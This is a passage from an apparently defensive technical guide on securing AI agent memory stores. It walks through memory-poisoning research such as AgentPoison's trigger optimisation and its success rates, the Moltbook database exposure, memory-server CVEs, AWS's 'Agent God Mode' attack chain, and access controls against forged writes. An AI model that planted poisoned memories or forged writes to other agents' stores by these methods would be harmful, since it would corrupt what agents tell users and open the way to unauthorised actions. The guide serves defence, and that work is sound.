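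A direct write is a change made through the store's own interface without passing through the agent, such as Ben's forged request. An agent-mediated write is a change the agent makes with its own valid permission, whatever prompted it, such as the update after Ben's email. Studies of memory poisoning differ in which kinds of write they allow the attacker, and their success rates mean little unless the reader knows which were allowed.

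Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, gave the attacker a strong position. The attacker could add a few entries to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and could inspect the model that computes embeddings. The attack plants harmful examples that contain a trigger, a short phrase which makes the agent retrieve them when it appears in a user's request. To find a good trigger, a program searches for words that

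minimise L_uni + λ L_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the embedding space, and L_cpt falls as they gather closer together. The weight λ balances the two. L_tar falls as the harmful action becomes more likely, and L_coh falls as the text reads more naturally. L_tar and L_coh must each stay below a limit η. The harmful examples end up in a separate region, so requests with the trigger usually retrieve them and ordinary requests rarely do.

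The paper's abstract reports average success above 80% with under 0.1% of entries poisoned. The team added 20 entries to about 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 to 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 to about 700 for a health-records agent, though the last is nearer 0.3%. The 80% matches the retrieval rate, since all the examples the agent retrieved were poisoned in 81.2% of tests. The attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. That is still high for so few entries, though the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, now old models.

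The chance of harm from a planted memory has three factors:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(harm | retrieved)

AgentPoison assumes that an attacker has already gained access to the memory store. It measures what happens after that, but not how likely an attacker is to get in.

In many later studies, the attacker has no access to the store. In *MemPoison* (2026), by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the attacker talks to the agent or plants text for it to read, and the harmful content becomes a memory only if it survives the extraction step. *MemoryDojo* (2026) lets the attacker add text once, to the result of one tool call, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. In Dash and colleagues' study, the attacker can only plant material that the agent reads, and can't pose as the user.

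| Study | What the attacker can do | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (AgentPoison) | Add entries to the store | Someone with the shop's API key |
| Wang and colleagues | Talk to the agent or plant text it reads | Ben in a chat, if customers share memory |
| *MemoryDojo* | Add text to one tool result | Someone who can edit a courier's tracking page |
| Dash and colleagues | Plant text the agent reads | The sender of an email |

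Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 95%, compared with 62.6% for AgentPoison, but the studies use different agents, tasks and measures of success, so these figures don't show that talking to an agent works better than writing to its store. Attacks that need only limited access may also be tested under unrealistic conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines MINJA, an earlier attack that worked through ordinary queries. MINJA reportedly got the memory written over 95% of the time, and the attack itself succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings.

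*MAFIA* (2026), another study of attacks through ordinary queries, argues that it is rarely fair to assume an attacker has direct write access, because outside users of deployed agents lack database-level privileges. That is reasonable for Ben in a chat window, but less reassuring for a hosted store, which accepts requests over a network from anyone with a valid key, or from anyone at all if a check is missing. Chen and colleagues give memory hosted by a third party as a practical case for their assumption. The shop can set their result aside only if it knows who can reach the store's interface and what checks the store applies to their requests.

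## Stores that do not check who is writing

In January 2026 anyone with a web browser could edit the database behind Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found the address and API key of its Supabase database in the JavaScript that its pages load. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that when they sent the database a request with that key, it returned the agents' names and login tokens, as it would have for an administrator.

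Moltbook's database held the platform's own data, and its posts were material that agents read rather than memories they had saved. But an agent that reads an altered post is in much the same position as one that retrieves an altered memory. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which can use its owner's files, passwords and online services. Instructions inserted into a popular post could therefore have reached many private machines.

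### Why closing reads left writes open

Moltbook's key was publishable, so it would normally appear in the browser. Such a key is safe only if the database limits what its holder can do.

The database controls access through grants and row-level security. A grant lets a class of users perform certain operations on a table, such as reading or adding rows. Row-level security limits those operations to particular rows. If a table's grants include anonymous visitors and it has no row-level rules, anyone with the publishable key can perform the granted operations on every row. Moltbook had no such rules, and Wiz traced the whole exposure to a single setting. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

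Wiz could read the tokens of about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Anyone who copied a token could also post as that agent through the site's normal interface, and the post would pass the site's checks. Closing the table doesn't cancel tokens that somebody has already copied.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. By 00:13 Moltbook's team had secured seven tables, including those for agents, their owners and private messages. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still change any post, and replaced the text of one with a test message. The team blocked writes 13 minutes later, before Wiz had restored the original text. Wiz then found more exposed tables, one containing 29,631 email addresses, and the team secured the last of these at 01:00.

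The first two fixes dealt with tables that held secrets. Posts are public, so a test of who could read them would have found nothing wrong, but nobody had restricted the separate permission to change them. The same could easily happen with agent memory. A shop might decide that strangers can safely see its opening hours and returns policy, and not ask whether strangers can edit them.

### A rule for Ana's memories

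If the shop kept its memories in a Supabase table called `memories`, with a column for the owner, it could protect them like this:

```
alter table memories enable row level security;

grant select, insert, update on memories to authenticated;

create policy "read own" on memories
  for select to authenticated
  using (owner = auth.uid());

create policy "add own" on memories
  for insert to authenticated
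  with check (owner = auth.uid());

create policy "change own" on memories
  for update to authenticated
  using (owner = auth.uid())
  with check (owner = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on row-level security, so the database refuses access to every row unless a policy allows it. `authenticated` is Supabase's name for logged-in visitors, and `auth.uid()` is the current visitor's user ID. A stranger with only the publishable key matches none of the policies.

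`select` means reading, `insert` means adding and `update` means changing. A `using` condition tests the existing row, and a `with check` condition tests the row as it would be after the request. The update policy has both, so Ana can't edit Ben's memory or make him the owner of one of hers. No policy covers deletion, so customers can't delete even their own records.

The agent's program on the shop's server writes memories, so the shop may not want customers' browsers to write them too. If so, it can leave out the last two policies and remove `insert` and `update` from the grants. Ana could then view her memories on a web page but change them only through the agent or the shop.

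None of these rules apply to the shop's own server if it uses a secret key. The policies stop a stranger who has copied the publishable key from the browser, but not a mistake in the shop's program, such as filing Ben's message under Ana.

### How many databases are open

Moltbook's mistake is common. In September 2026 news sites reported that more than 16,000 Supabase databases had faulty permissions. The number comes from *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*, a study that the security company UpGuard published on 23 September. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, gives the fullest account of the method:

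1. UpGuard collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase.
2. It looked for each project's address and publishable key in the site's public code.
3. It tested whether the key could read a table called `users`. Where there was no such table, the database's error message sometimes suggested the name of another one.

This produced 16,326 databases with readable tables. *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, by Abbi Labs, a company that sells scans of such apps, reports that 9,104 of them contained personal data. Antipov is more careful about this. UpGuard mostly looked at table structures and column names, so the evidence of personal data is usually the presence of a column, such as one for email addresses. It examined a few databases in detail, and one contained 884 passwords in plain text.

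The study counted databases, not apps, and did not test whether outsiders could write to them. Dividing 16,326 by 300,000 gives a rough rate of about 5%, since several domains can share one database. A readable `users` table may also be intentional, for example on a site with public profiles. But a shop with a locked `users` table and an open `memories` table could have passed the test. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that the researchers blame apps designed by AI coding agents.

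A later survey found a much higher rate because it counted something else. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt on projects made with Lovable, a tool that builds apps from written requests. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), 34,545 of the projects the survey found kept their data in Supabase, and 24,664 of these (71%) sent database entries to visitors without a login. Pages that show products or articles to the public are supposed to do this. The 7,403 projects (about 21%) whose entries included email addresses are a better guide to how many exposed private data, though some of those addresses were probably meant to be public too.

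Only one of these surveys, Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), counted writes separately. It covers Supabase apps that people built with AI tools. Of the 1,072 apps, 14 accepted new rows without authentication and 39 had fully readable tables. The 98% in the title includes apps with any flaw, and about half of the individual findings were low severity or informational.

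About 1.3% of those apps would have let a stranger add data. If UpGuard's databases had the same ratio of writable to readable, nearly 6,000 would accept writes from strangers. This is a guess based on a sample of 14, from a study by a company that sells security tools. The two groups of apps may also differ a lot. Still, it suggests that open writes are less common than open reads but not rare.

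None of the surveys shows how many of these databases hold agent memory. The nearest case is an older one in UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us*, which describes an exposed database at My Jedai, a Russian service that lets customers build their own AI in a few minutes. The database ran on Chroma, software for storing text and searching it by meaning, and held 341 collections of documents. My Jedai secured it the day after UpGuard's warning in May 2025.

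### Changing the default

Responsibility for preventing this is disputed. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) records an earlier complaint that weak row-level security in Lovable let strangers read or write the tables of sites it had generated. Lovable disputes that this is a flaw in its product, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. AWS takes formally the same position on memory poisoning, but the position is harder to defend when the customer chose the tool because they don't write code, and the tool created the tables.

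Supabase, by contrast, has tightened its defaults. Under a change that Supabase (2026) announced on 28 April, developers must grant access before new tables in the standard public area of a database can be reached over the web. The company began making this the default for new projects on 30 May and set 30 October as the date for applying it to existing ones. If a developer forgets to grant access, the app now noticeably fails instead of working for everyone, including strangers.

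This doesn't repair old tables, which keep their current grants, as Supabase told customers in a notice. It also doesn't limit what a developer can grant. An AI agent that meets a permission error may well grant every operation to everyone, which will make the app work. Supabase turns row-level security on by default for tables created in its dashboard, but Antipov warns that scripts, outside tools and AI agents can create tables without it. This gap is large because agents create so many of Supabase's new databases.

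### Flaws in memory servers

Dedicated memory software can have the same kind of fault in its own code. In 2026 researchers published six such flaws in the public version of Mem0 and in mcp-memory-service, two open-source projects that operators can run themselves. Mcp-memory-service gives AI assistants a searchable long-term memory through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each flaw has a number in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

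| Flaw | Software | What was missing | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31245 | Mem0 server | Authentication for adding memories | 1.0.0 | No fix listed |
| CVE-2026-31240 | Mem0 server | Authentication for changing or deleting memories | 1.0.0 | No fix listed |
| CVE-2026-59705 | OpenMemory, a part of Mem0 | Authentication for reading, writing and deleting | Releases up to 2.0.4 listed | Sources conflict |
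| CVE-2026-33010 | mcp-memory-service | Limits on which websites may use it | Before 10.25.1 | 10.25.1 |
| CVE-2026-49291 | mcp-memory-service | Authorisation for writes through MCP | Before 10.65.3 | 10.65.3 |
| CVE-2026-50027 | mcp-memory-service | Authentication for document requests | Before 10.67.1 | 10.67.1 |

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, anyone who could reach a Mem0 1.0.0 server could add memories without proving who they were. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31240* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same flaw for changing, overwriting and deleting memories. Every memory on such a server fails Lin and colleagues' Write Authorization condition, including Ana's real address and any forged one, so the operator can't later use the server's authentication to tell them apart.

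The severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, seem to fit ordinary databases better than agent memory. Changing memories scored 7.5, while adding them scored 5.3, with a "low" effect on integrity. This ranking makes sense for a list of orders, where a false extra order does less damage than the loss of real ones. But AgentPoison showed that a few entries added to an agent's memory can be enough to cause harm.

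OpenMemory had the wider gap. A caller could name any user and read, write or delete that user's memories, and could also pause memory for all users at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026) lists code change a3154d5 as the fix, but VulnCheck's *mem0*, the original advisory, lists every version up to and including that change as affected. The advisory is probably the safer guide, so operators shouldn't assume that a copy containing a3154d5 is fixed. Operators can check their own servers by trying to add a harmless test memory without credentials.

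All three Mem0 entries concern code in the company's public repository, not its hosted platform, where a program has to send an API key with its request.

### A check on one route and none on another

The other failures in mcp-memory-service are less obvious because the software did have authentication. Programs could log in through OAuth, a standard that gives each program a token with limited permissions, called scopes. A reporting tool, for example, might get a token with only the read scope.

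The service's ordinary web interface required the write scope to store or delete a memory, but its MCP route checked only for the read scope before running whichever function a request named, including those that store and delete. OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026) classes this as missing authorisation. The reporting tool could have logged in correctly as itself and then deleted Ana's address.

The document route, which let users upload files and turned them into memories, had no authentication, even when the operator had set an API key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2624* (2026) reports a test on a server with a key. The main memory route refused a request without the key, but the document route accepted an upload without it and then deleted a memory that a legitimate user had stored. The programmers had already written the necessary check and used it in the file for memories, but not in the file for documents.

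In the cross-site flaw, the user's own browser sends the request. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's responses, but a server can make exceptions by listing the sites it trusts, a mechanism called cross-origin resource sharing. By default, mcp-memory-service trusted every site on the web. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, showed that a page the user visited could read everything in the store if the user had turned on the web interface and allowed anonymous access.

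Pluto says the page could also create and delete memories, which it rightly considers worse than stealing them. But the code it quotes gives anonymous callers only read permission, so writing would probably have required another flaw. Versions from that time had two such flaws, as the MCP route accepted writes from callers with read permission and the document route accepted writes from anyone.

Pluto also argues that "nobody misconfigured anything" because the dangerous settings were defaults, which is mostly fair. The service listened on all network connections and trusted all websites by default, but the web interface and anonymous access were off until the user turned them on. Pluto's stronger point is that the documentation led users towards anonymous access as the easiest way to get the dashboard working. The maintainer fixed the flaw two days after Pluto reported it in March.

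### Is self-hosting a remedy?

An operator that moved to one of these self-hosted servers to keep custody of its customers' data would also have taken on the server's flaws. The document flaw is the strongest evidence against treating self-hosting as a security measure in itself, because it affected even operators who had set a key and could see the main route rejecting requests without it.

Self-hosting also makes the operator responsible for updates. A provider can repair its hosted service for every customer at once, but a repair to mcp-memory-service protects only the people who install it, and a small business may have nobody who reads the security notices. Someone who updated in March to fix the cross-site flaw had to update again for each of the two later flaws.

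Counts of published flaws are biased against self-hosted software, so they don't show that hosted memory services are safer. Anyone can inspect open-source code, so outsiders find its flaws and publish them. They usually can't inspect a provider's code, and a provider can repair a fault without telling anyone. Nobody outside the providers can estimate the size of this bias. The Supabase cases also show that professional hosting helps little when the operator's own settings give strangers access.

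Self-hosting has one advantage, which is that the operator can put the server where strangers can't reach it. The operator has to do this deliberately, since mcp-memory-service listened on all network connections by default.

### Checks that would have stopped these writes

Most of these flaws arose because a route or table was open by default. A program that denies by default refuses every request unless the operator or programmer has explicitly allowed it, so a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate user instead of admitting a stranger. Denying by default would have stopped the writes at Moltbook, in all three Mem0 cases and on the document route.

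Requiring a login wouldn't have been enough for the MCP route, which already required one. The service also needed to authorise each operation separately. The most reliable place for this check is inside the function that stores or deletes a memory. Every route has to call that function, so a programmer who adds a new route can't forget the check.

Operators can test for both problems by trying each operation as each kind of caller. For the policy above, with a reporting tool that the shop has allowed to read Ana's records, the results should be:

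| Operation on Ana's memories | No credentials | Read-only tool | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Add | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Change | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Delete | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Moltbook's posts would have failed in the "change" row, and the MCP route would have failed in the middle column. The document flaw would have appeared only if the operator had repeated the test on that route, so the table has to cover every route into the store. The shop should also add Ben as a caller, since he has a valid login but no right to Ana's records.

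An operator has to check the stored data after each attempted write, as well as the response. When row-level security hides a row from an update, Postgres reports success with no rows changed rather than an error, and a tester could mistake this for a successful write. Scanners can do some of this work. Supabase's *Aikido* describes one from a partner company that tests reading and writing on each table. The tests should run on a copy of the store or on dummy records, because a successful test write to live memory adds a false memory.

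Keeping the server off the public internet would have protected the Mem0 servers and the document route from remote strangers, even before anyone knew about the flaws. A self-hosted store that only the shop's own agent uses doesn't need a public address. This helps less with a hosted store, which has to accept requests from outside the provider's network. It also wouldn't have stopped the cross-site attack, because the browser that sent the request was already on the user's machine. To stop that attack, the server needs a login and a list of trusted websites that contains only its own dashboard.

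## Keeping users and agents apart in a shared store

A login check keeps strangers out of a memory store, but it doesn't keep Ana, Ben and the shop's agents apart, because they are all allowed to use it. Mem0 separates Ana's memories from Ben's with the `user_id` field, but anyone who holds the shop's key can enter either name or a made-up one. The field is therefore no evidence of who sent a memory.

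Hosted services call each customer organisation a tenant. Tenant isolation means one tenant can't read or change another's data, and providers usually enforce it by tying each key to one tenant. The shop's key gives no access to a rival shop's memories. But Ana and Ben belong to the same tenant, and so do the support agent and the returns agent, so the shop has to separate them itself with whatever controls the provider offers.

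*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how three products keep users' memories separate. Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on user, agent, session and app. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the logged-in account. Their makers authenticate the person directly, whereas Mem0 relies on the shop to have done so.

### A write under the wrong name

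Suppose Ana is logged in to the shop's website, and her browser sends this request:

```
{
  "user_id": "ben",
  "text": "Send parcels to Dock Road"
}
```

The page would normally send "ana", but Ana can edit the request with tools built into her browser. The shop's server then runs this line:

```
memory.add(request.text, user_id=request.user_id)
```

The server confirms that Ana's login is valid. It then copies the user label "ben" from her request, attaches the shop's key and sends everything to Mem0. Mem0 accepts the key and files the memory under Ben, so his next parcel goes to Dock Road. The login and key checks both worked, but neither tested whether the label matched Ana's login.

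A model can cause the same error without any tampering. If the agent's tool for saving memories takes a user identifier and a text, the model chooses both. If Ana mentions that her neighbour Ben also wants his parcels left at the depot, the model might save this under Ben's identifier.

The repair is to take the identifier from the authenticated session:

```
memory.add(request.text, user_id=session.user_id)
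```

When Ana logs in, the server creates a session and gives her browser a long random token. On each later request, the server uses the token to find her account. The browser no longer supplies the identifier, and the model's tool accepts only the text. If a request still contains a `user_id`, the server should probably reject and log it, because the shop's own page has no reason to send one.

The same approach works for agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a hosted memory service that can issue a key to a single agent. When a request uses that key, MemClaw removes any agent name the caller supplied and inserts the one tied to the key.

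Some requests, such as a job that summarises the day's chats overnight, have no live session. The server should attach the customer's identifier when it creates the job, while the login session is still available, because guessing the identity later is dangerous. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) describes a system that tries a series of fallbacks to find the current user. An agent might exploit this by registering as the target user's most recent session before the real one does. The system would then apply its access rules correctly, but to the wrong person's memories.

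Shop employees are a harder case because their requests have to identify the customer they are helping. When Ana phones the shop, for example, the employee's request must contain her identifier. The server should take the employee's identity from the session and the customer's from the request, then check that this employee may edit this customer's record.

### Four ways to divide the memories

Once the program has the right identifier, it can use it in several ways:

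| Method | How it keeps Ben's memories out of Ana's session | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | The program opens only Ana's store | One key opens every store, and the program picks the wrong one |
| Namespaces | The request names Ana's partition | The caller can name any partition |
| Ownership filters | The search considers only records with Ana's identifier | One route into the store omits the filter |
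| Checks on returned records | The program discards records that belong to anyone else | The record names the wrong owner |

*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures stop one user's memories from reaching another. According to Lin and colleagues, the experiment used synthetic users. When the users' memories shared a common pool, retrieval returned other users' entries, as you'd expect from a search by meaning. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner and checking the returned context each blocked the leak.

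Even if each measure works alone, a shop has reason to use two, because a programmer may forget to filter a search and a check on the returned records can catch the omission. But the measures aren't fully independent, because they all use the same identifier. If the program mistakes Ana for Ben, it opens Ben's partition, filters for Ben's records and checks that the results belong to Ben, so none of the measures catches the error.

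Filtering before the search ranks its results is safer and also gives better answers. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,767 queries in which searching within a trusted namespace found more of the relevant memories than searching the whole store, whatever the retrieval budget. Zep also advises against fetching a broad set of results and filtering them in the application. The check on returned records should therefore be only a backstop.

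Strict separation prevents users from benefiting from each other's memories. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) measured this loss on EHRAgent, a health-records agent with a shared memory, in a test where the attacker was one of the legitimate users. Complete isolation stopped the attack but removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. *SAFE-Mem*'s own design, which lets users share memories but limits the authority of each one to its owner, removed only 2.0%.

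Under that design, the attack still led the agent to draft code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but an ownership check blocked the code because the patient's identifier came only from someone else's entries. With the check switched off, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

Whether the shop should isolate or share a memory depends on what kind it is. Ben has no use for Ana's address, so isolating it has almost no downside. A note on how to fill in a customs form, however, might help every customer. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* warns against sharing by default, but accepts shared partitions for material like this if the operator creates them deliberately and controls which agents can reach them.

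### Why a blocked read doesn't prove a blocked write

*MemLeak* concerns what a search returns, so its results don't establish who can write. Suppose Ben manages to add "Ana wants parcels sent to Dock Road" with Ana named as the owner. Even with perfect read isolation, Ana's agent would retrieve the forgery when it searched for her records, because a record with her name on it passes the check on returned records.

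*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* reports that in 450 trials with every memory marked private, no agent could retrieve another's memories. It also acknowledges that the system enforces "visibility, not integrity or provenance", so a malicious agent that maintains user profiles can still corrupt the information an assistant agent uses about a user. Lin and colleagues likewise set separate requirements for changing memories (Write Authorization) and reading them (Principal-Scoped Retrieval).

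A successful test of one route doesn't prove that other reads are safe. On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, their own service, with four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets. Of the 192 attempts, 164 should have found nothing because the agent wasn't allowed to read the secret.

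Each of the 164 searches included a filter for the searching agent's own group, but 72 (44%) still returned the secret. That is unlikely to be a general rate for the product, because a separate experiment on the same service found no leaks in 80 searches from outside the group. All 164 requests that named the secret's identifier succeeded, but that alone was not a fault, because the test used a key that covers the whole tenant.

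The clearer failure involved a key tied to one agent. The agent had no permission to read other groups' memories, but it fetched one anyway. MemClaw had correctly identified the agent, but the function that fetched the record checked only the tenant. The team fixed this the next day, and MemClaw then blocked all 36 forbidden reads in a new test.

The evidence for the original fault is one dated test and a reading of the code, both from people who built the service, though they had little reason to invent a fault in their own product. These tests only tried reading memories, so they don't show whether an agent could have changed another group's memories.

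For writes, the danger is often a record's identifier. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, considers someone who is logged in to manage one agent and guesses or obtains the identifier of another agent's memory. Without an ownership check, that person could approve, reject, delete or merge it. The repair puts the check inside the command that makes the change. For the shop it might look like this:

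```
update memories
set text = 'Send parcels to Dock Road'
where id = 'mem-0417'
  and owner = 'ben'
```

The server takes `'ben'` from the session. Record mem-0417 belongs to Ana, so the command matches no rows and changes nothing. The same command checks the owner and makes the change, so a programmer can't forget the check. A merge involves two records, so *memorywire* checks both. It also gives the same response whichever condition failed, so a caller can't use error messages to discover which identifiers exist.

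*memorywire* lists a remaining weakness in its own web interface, where everyone shares one access token. The software can stop one agent's session from changing another agent's memories, but it can't distinguish between the people who manage those agents.

To test write isolation, the shop should log in as Ben and try to:

- add a memory under Ana's identifier
- change one of Ana's records
- make Ana the owner of one of Ben's records
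- merge one of Ana's records into his own
- delete one of Ana's records.

Here too the tester has to inspect the store itself. Asking the agent a question is a poor substitute, even when testing reads, because the answer may not mention a memory that the model should never have received. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) therefore scores the records that a search returns, before any model writes an answer. It argues that tests of answer quality can miss cases where a search returned memories from outside its intended scope, or ones that newer entries had replaced.

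### The AgentCore starter toolkit

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore is a command-line program that sets up a new agent by creating a place for it to run, a memory store, a repository for its packaged code and a role. The role is the set of permissions the agent's program acts with. It is defined in IAM (Identity and Access Management), the permission system for AWS accounts.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role that the toolkit generated by default. Its memory permissions, which included creating events and managing memory records, applied to `memory/*`, meaning every memory store in the account. An agent with this role could therefore read or poison the memory of every other agent in the account. If the shop had used the toolkit for all its agents, a bot that answers questions about opening hours could have rewritten the refunds agent's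 memory.

The main barrier was the MemoryID, an identifier that each request has to include. It consisted of the agent's name followed by random-looking characters, so an attacker would have struggled to guess it. But the same default role let every agent download the packaged code of every other agent in the account. Unit 42 downloaded one of these packages and found the MemoryID in a text file.

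Unit 42 calls the attack "Agent God Mode". It has four steps:

1. The attacker gains control of one agent in the account.
2. Using that agent's role, the attacker downloads the target agent's package.
3. The attacker finds the target's MemoryID in the package.
4. The attacker uses the MemoryID to copy or change the target's memory.

Unit 42 gives evidence of the download and the recovered identifier, but it infers the last step from the permissions and doesn't show an altered memory. The inference seems sound, because the role already allowed the operation and the attacker now had the only missing information. The first step limits the attack, however, since the default role gave nothing to someone with no foothold in the account. The role's permissions also applied only within the account, so an operator that ran its agents in separate accounts would have contained the damage.

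The broader mistake was to treat an identifier as a password. Identifiers appear in settings files, logs and error messages, and the people who handle these have no reason to keep the identifiers secret. A store should refuse an unauthorised caller even if the caller knows the identifier.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It said the generated roles have a flat permission structure that doesn't follow least privilege (giving each principal only the permissions its task needs) and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

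This advice is right, but a warning is a weak defence. An agent with an overly broad role works just as well as one with a narrow role, so successful tests don't show a developer that the role needs to change before customers use the agent. Unit 42 describes a change to the documentation but doesn't mention any narrowing of the default role. Operators who started with the toolkit should write a custom role for each agent that names the one memory store it needs.

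### Permissions for agents and for people

A custom role can also limit an agent to part of a store. AWS recommends giving each agent its own role, with access only to certain namespace prefixes. For example, the support agent might have access only to `/support-agent/`, and the returns agent only to `/returns-agent/`. If the returns agent builds the wrong namespace and tries to save a card number in the support agent's partition, IAM denies the request.

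This separates agents but not necessarily customers. The support agent uses the same role for Ana and Ben, so its requests for both come from the same IAM principal. A policy can require a particular actor identifier, AgentCore's equivalent of Mem0's `user_id`, but the shop would need a different set of permissions for each customer.

AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* describes using the customer's own login instead. When Ana signs in through OAuth, the login service issues a signed token containing claims, which are statements about her. The `sub` claim holds her identifier. The signature lets other programs detect any alteration. The shop's agent sends this token with each memory request to a gateway, a program that sits in front of the memory store. The gateway checks the token, then applies rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for access policies.

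A rule for the shop, in words, might be:

> Allow a caller who has signed in through OAuth to add an event if the request contains an actor identifier that matches the `sub` claim in the caller's token.

An event is a piece of conversation from which AgentCore later extracts memories. The main check in Cedar is `context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")`. If the model supplies Ben's identifier during Ana's session, the two values differ and the gateway refuses the write. This needs no separate rule, because Cedar denies anything that no rule allows.

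The comparison protects Ben if the shop's program copies the wrong identifier into the request, but not if the program sends the wrong token. It also doesn't check whether the text is true, so if Ana pastes in the fake courier's email, the agent can save the false depot under her name with her valid token.

The gateway can apply its rules only to requests that pass through it. A program with suitable IAM permissions could bypass it and access the memory store directly. To prevent this, the shop can attach a resource policy, a set of permissions on the store itself, that allows access only through the gateway.

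Not every kind of write has a useful check. The table combines AWS's guide with its list of IAM conditions, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*:

| Request | What IAM can test | What Cedar can test |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an event | Actor and session in the request | Whether the actor matches the caller's token |
| Create or update records in a batch | Namespace | No rules available |
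| Delete one record | Tags on the whole store | The caller, the store and the record's identifier |
| Delete records in a batch | Tags on the whole store | No rules available |

Batch requests are a gap because each can contain many records, and Cedar's policy engine can't evaluate the records individually. A batch might include nine of Ana's memories and one of Ben's. The shop can use IAM to refuse batch requests from its support agent and allow them only from a separate import program whose own code checks every record's owner.

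Deleting a single record is also awkward because the address of the request contains the record's identifier but no actor, so the rule above has nothing to compare with Ana's token. It is probably safest to give the agent no permission to delete records. A program on the shop's server could look up the owner, then delete the record on the customer's behalf.

Many existing applications use their own customer numbers as actor identifiers, and these won't match the `sub` claim from an outside login service. AWS suggests adding the customer number to the token as a custom claim, which avoids changing any stored data. An application that switches to `sub` instead will usually have both old and new identifiers in its store for a while.

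The gateway also has a trial mode, which logs the result of each rule without blocking anything. AWS recommends using it first, since a rule that refers to a missing field can block legitimate requests. If the operator then forgets to turn on enforcement, the gateway will keep logging unauthorised writes without stopping them.

### Zep's policies for agent keys

In Zep, an agent access policy attached to an agent's API key limits which actions the key permits and which sources it can use. The policy can also restrict reads according to labels on the source material. If the shop has an agent that only answers questions, it could give that agent a key without write permission. Zep would then reject a write even if someone had tricked the model into attempting one.

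Zep's policy is closer to AWS's roles than to the Cedar rule because it applies to requests made with a particular key, and the support agent may use one key for all its customers. The application therefore still has to take the customer's identifier from the login. If it uses the wrong identifier, AWS's gateway can catch the error by comparing the customer's token with the request, but a shared Zep key doesn't provide that check.

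Zep also advises operators to give the model specific write operations rather than a general connection to the memory service. The shop could offer a tool that saves a delivery preference for the current customer, with no parameter for the customer's name. Operators can easily do this with any provider, and it limits what the model can do by mistake.

Neither company's memory rules cover the agent's other tools, such as one that issues refunds. Zep logs its access-policy decisions on memory requests. Repeated refusals for one agent might mean somebody is trying to misuse it, though a programming error would look much the same.

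### Storing and replacing keys

Anyone who steals a key with broad permissions can ignore most of these distinctions. The key should stay on the shop's server, in a system designed for secrets, where only the programs that need it can fetch it. It shouldn't be in a web page, in the source code or in the agent's package. A key in the file where Unit 42 found the MemoryID would have been just as easy to take.

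The model doesn't need to have the key in its prompt either. It can call a memory operation by name, and ordinary code can attach the key before sending the request. A key in the prompt could end up in an answer, a log or even a stored memory.

AgentCore has a token vault for such credentials. AWS lists a separate permission for retrieving an API key from the vault, so an operator can decide which agents may fetch which keys. The vault doesn't help if every agent's role can fetch every credential.

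Each agent should have its own key where the provider allows it. The shop can then give the returns agent fewer permissions and cancel its key without stopping the support agent. Separate keys also let the logs show which agent's key was used to make a false entry. Test systems need their own keys too, since people tend to guard those systems less carefully.

Rotation means replacing a key regularly, so that a stolen copy eventually stops working. If the provider allows two active keys, the shop can do this without interrupting its service:

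1. Create a new key with the same permissions or fewer.
2. Give it to the program that needs it.
3. Confirm in the logs that nothing still uses the old key.
4. Cancel the old key.

If the shop knows someone has copied a key, it should cancel it at once and accept a short interruption. Replacing the key won't remove anything the thief has already written, so the shop also has to examine the changes made with the old key.

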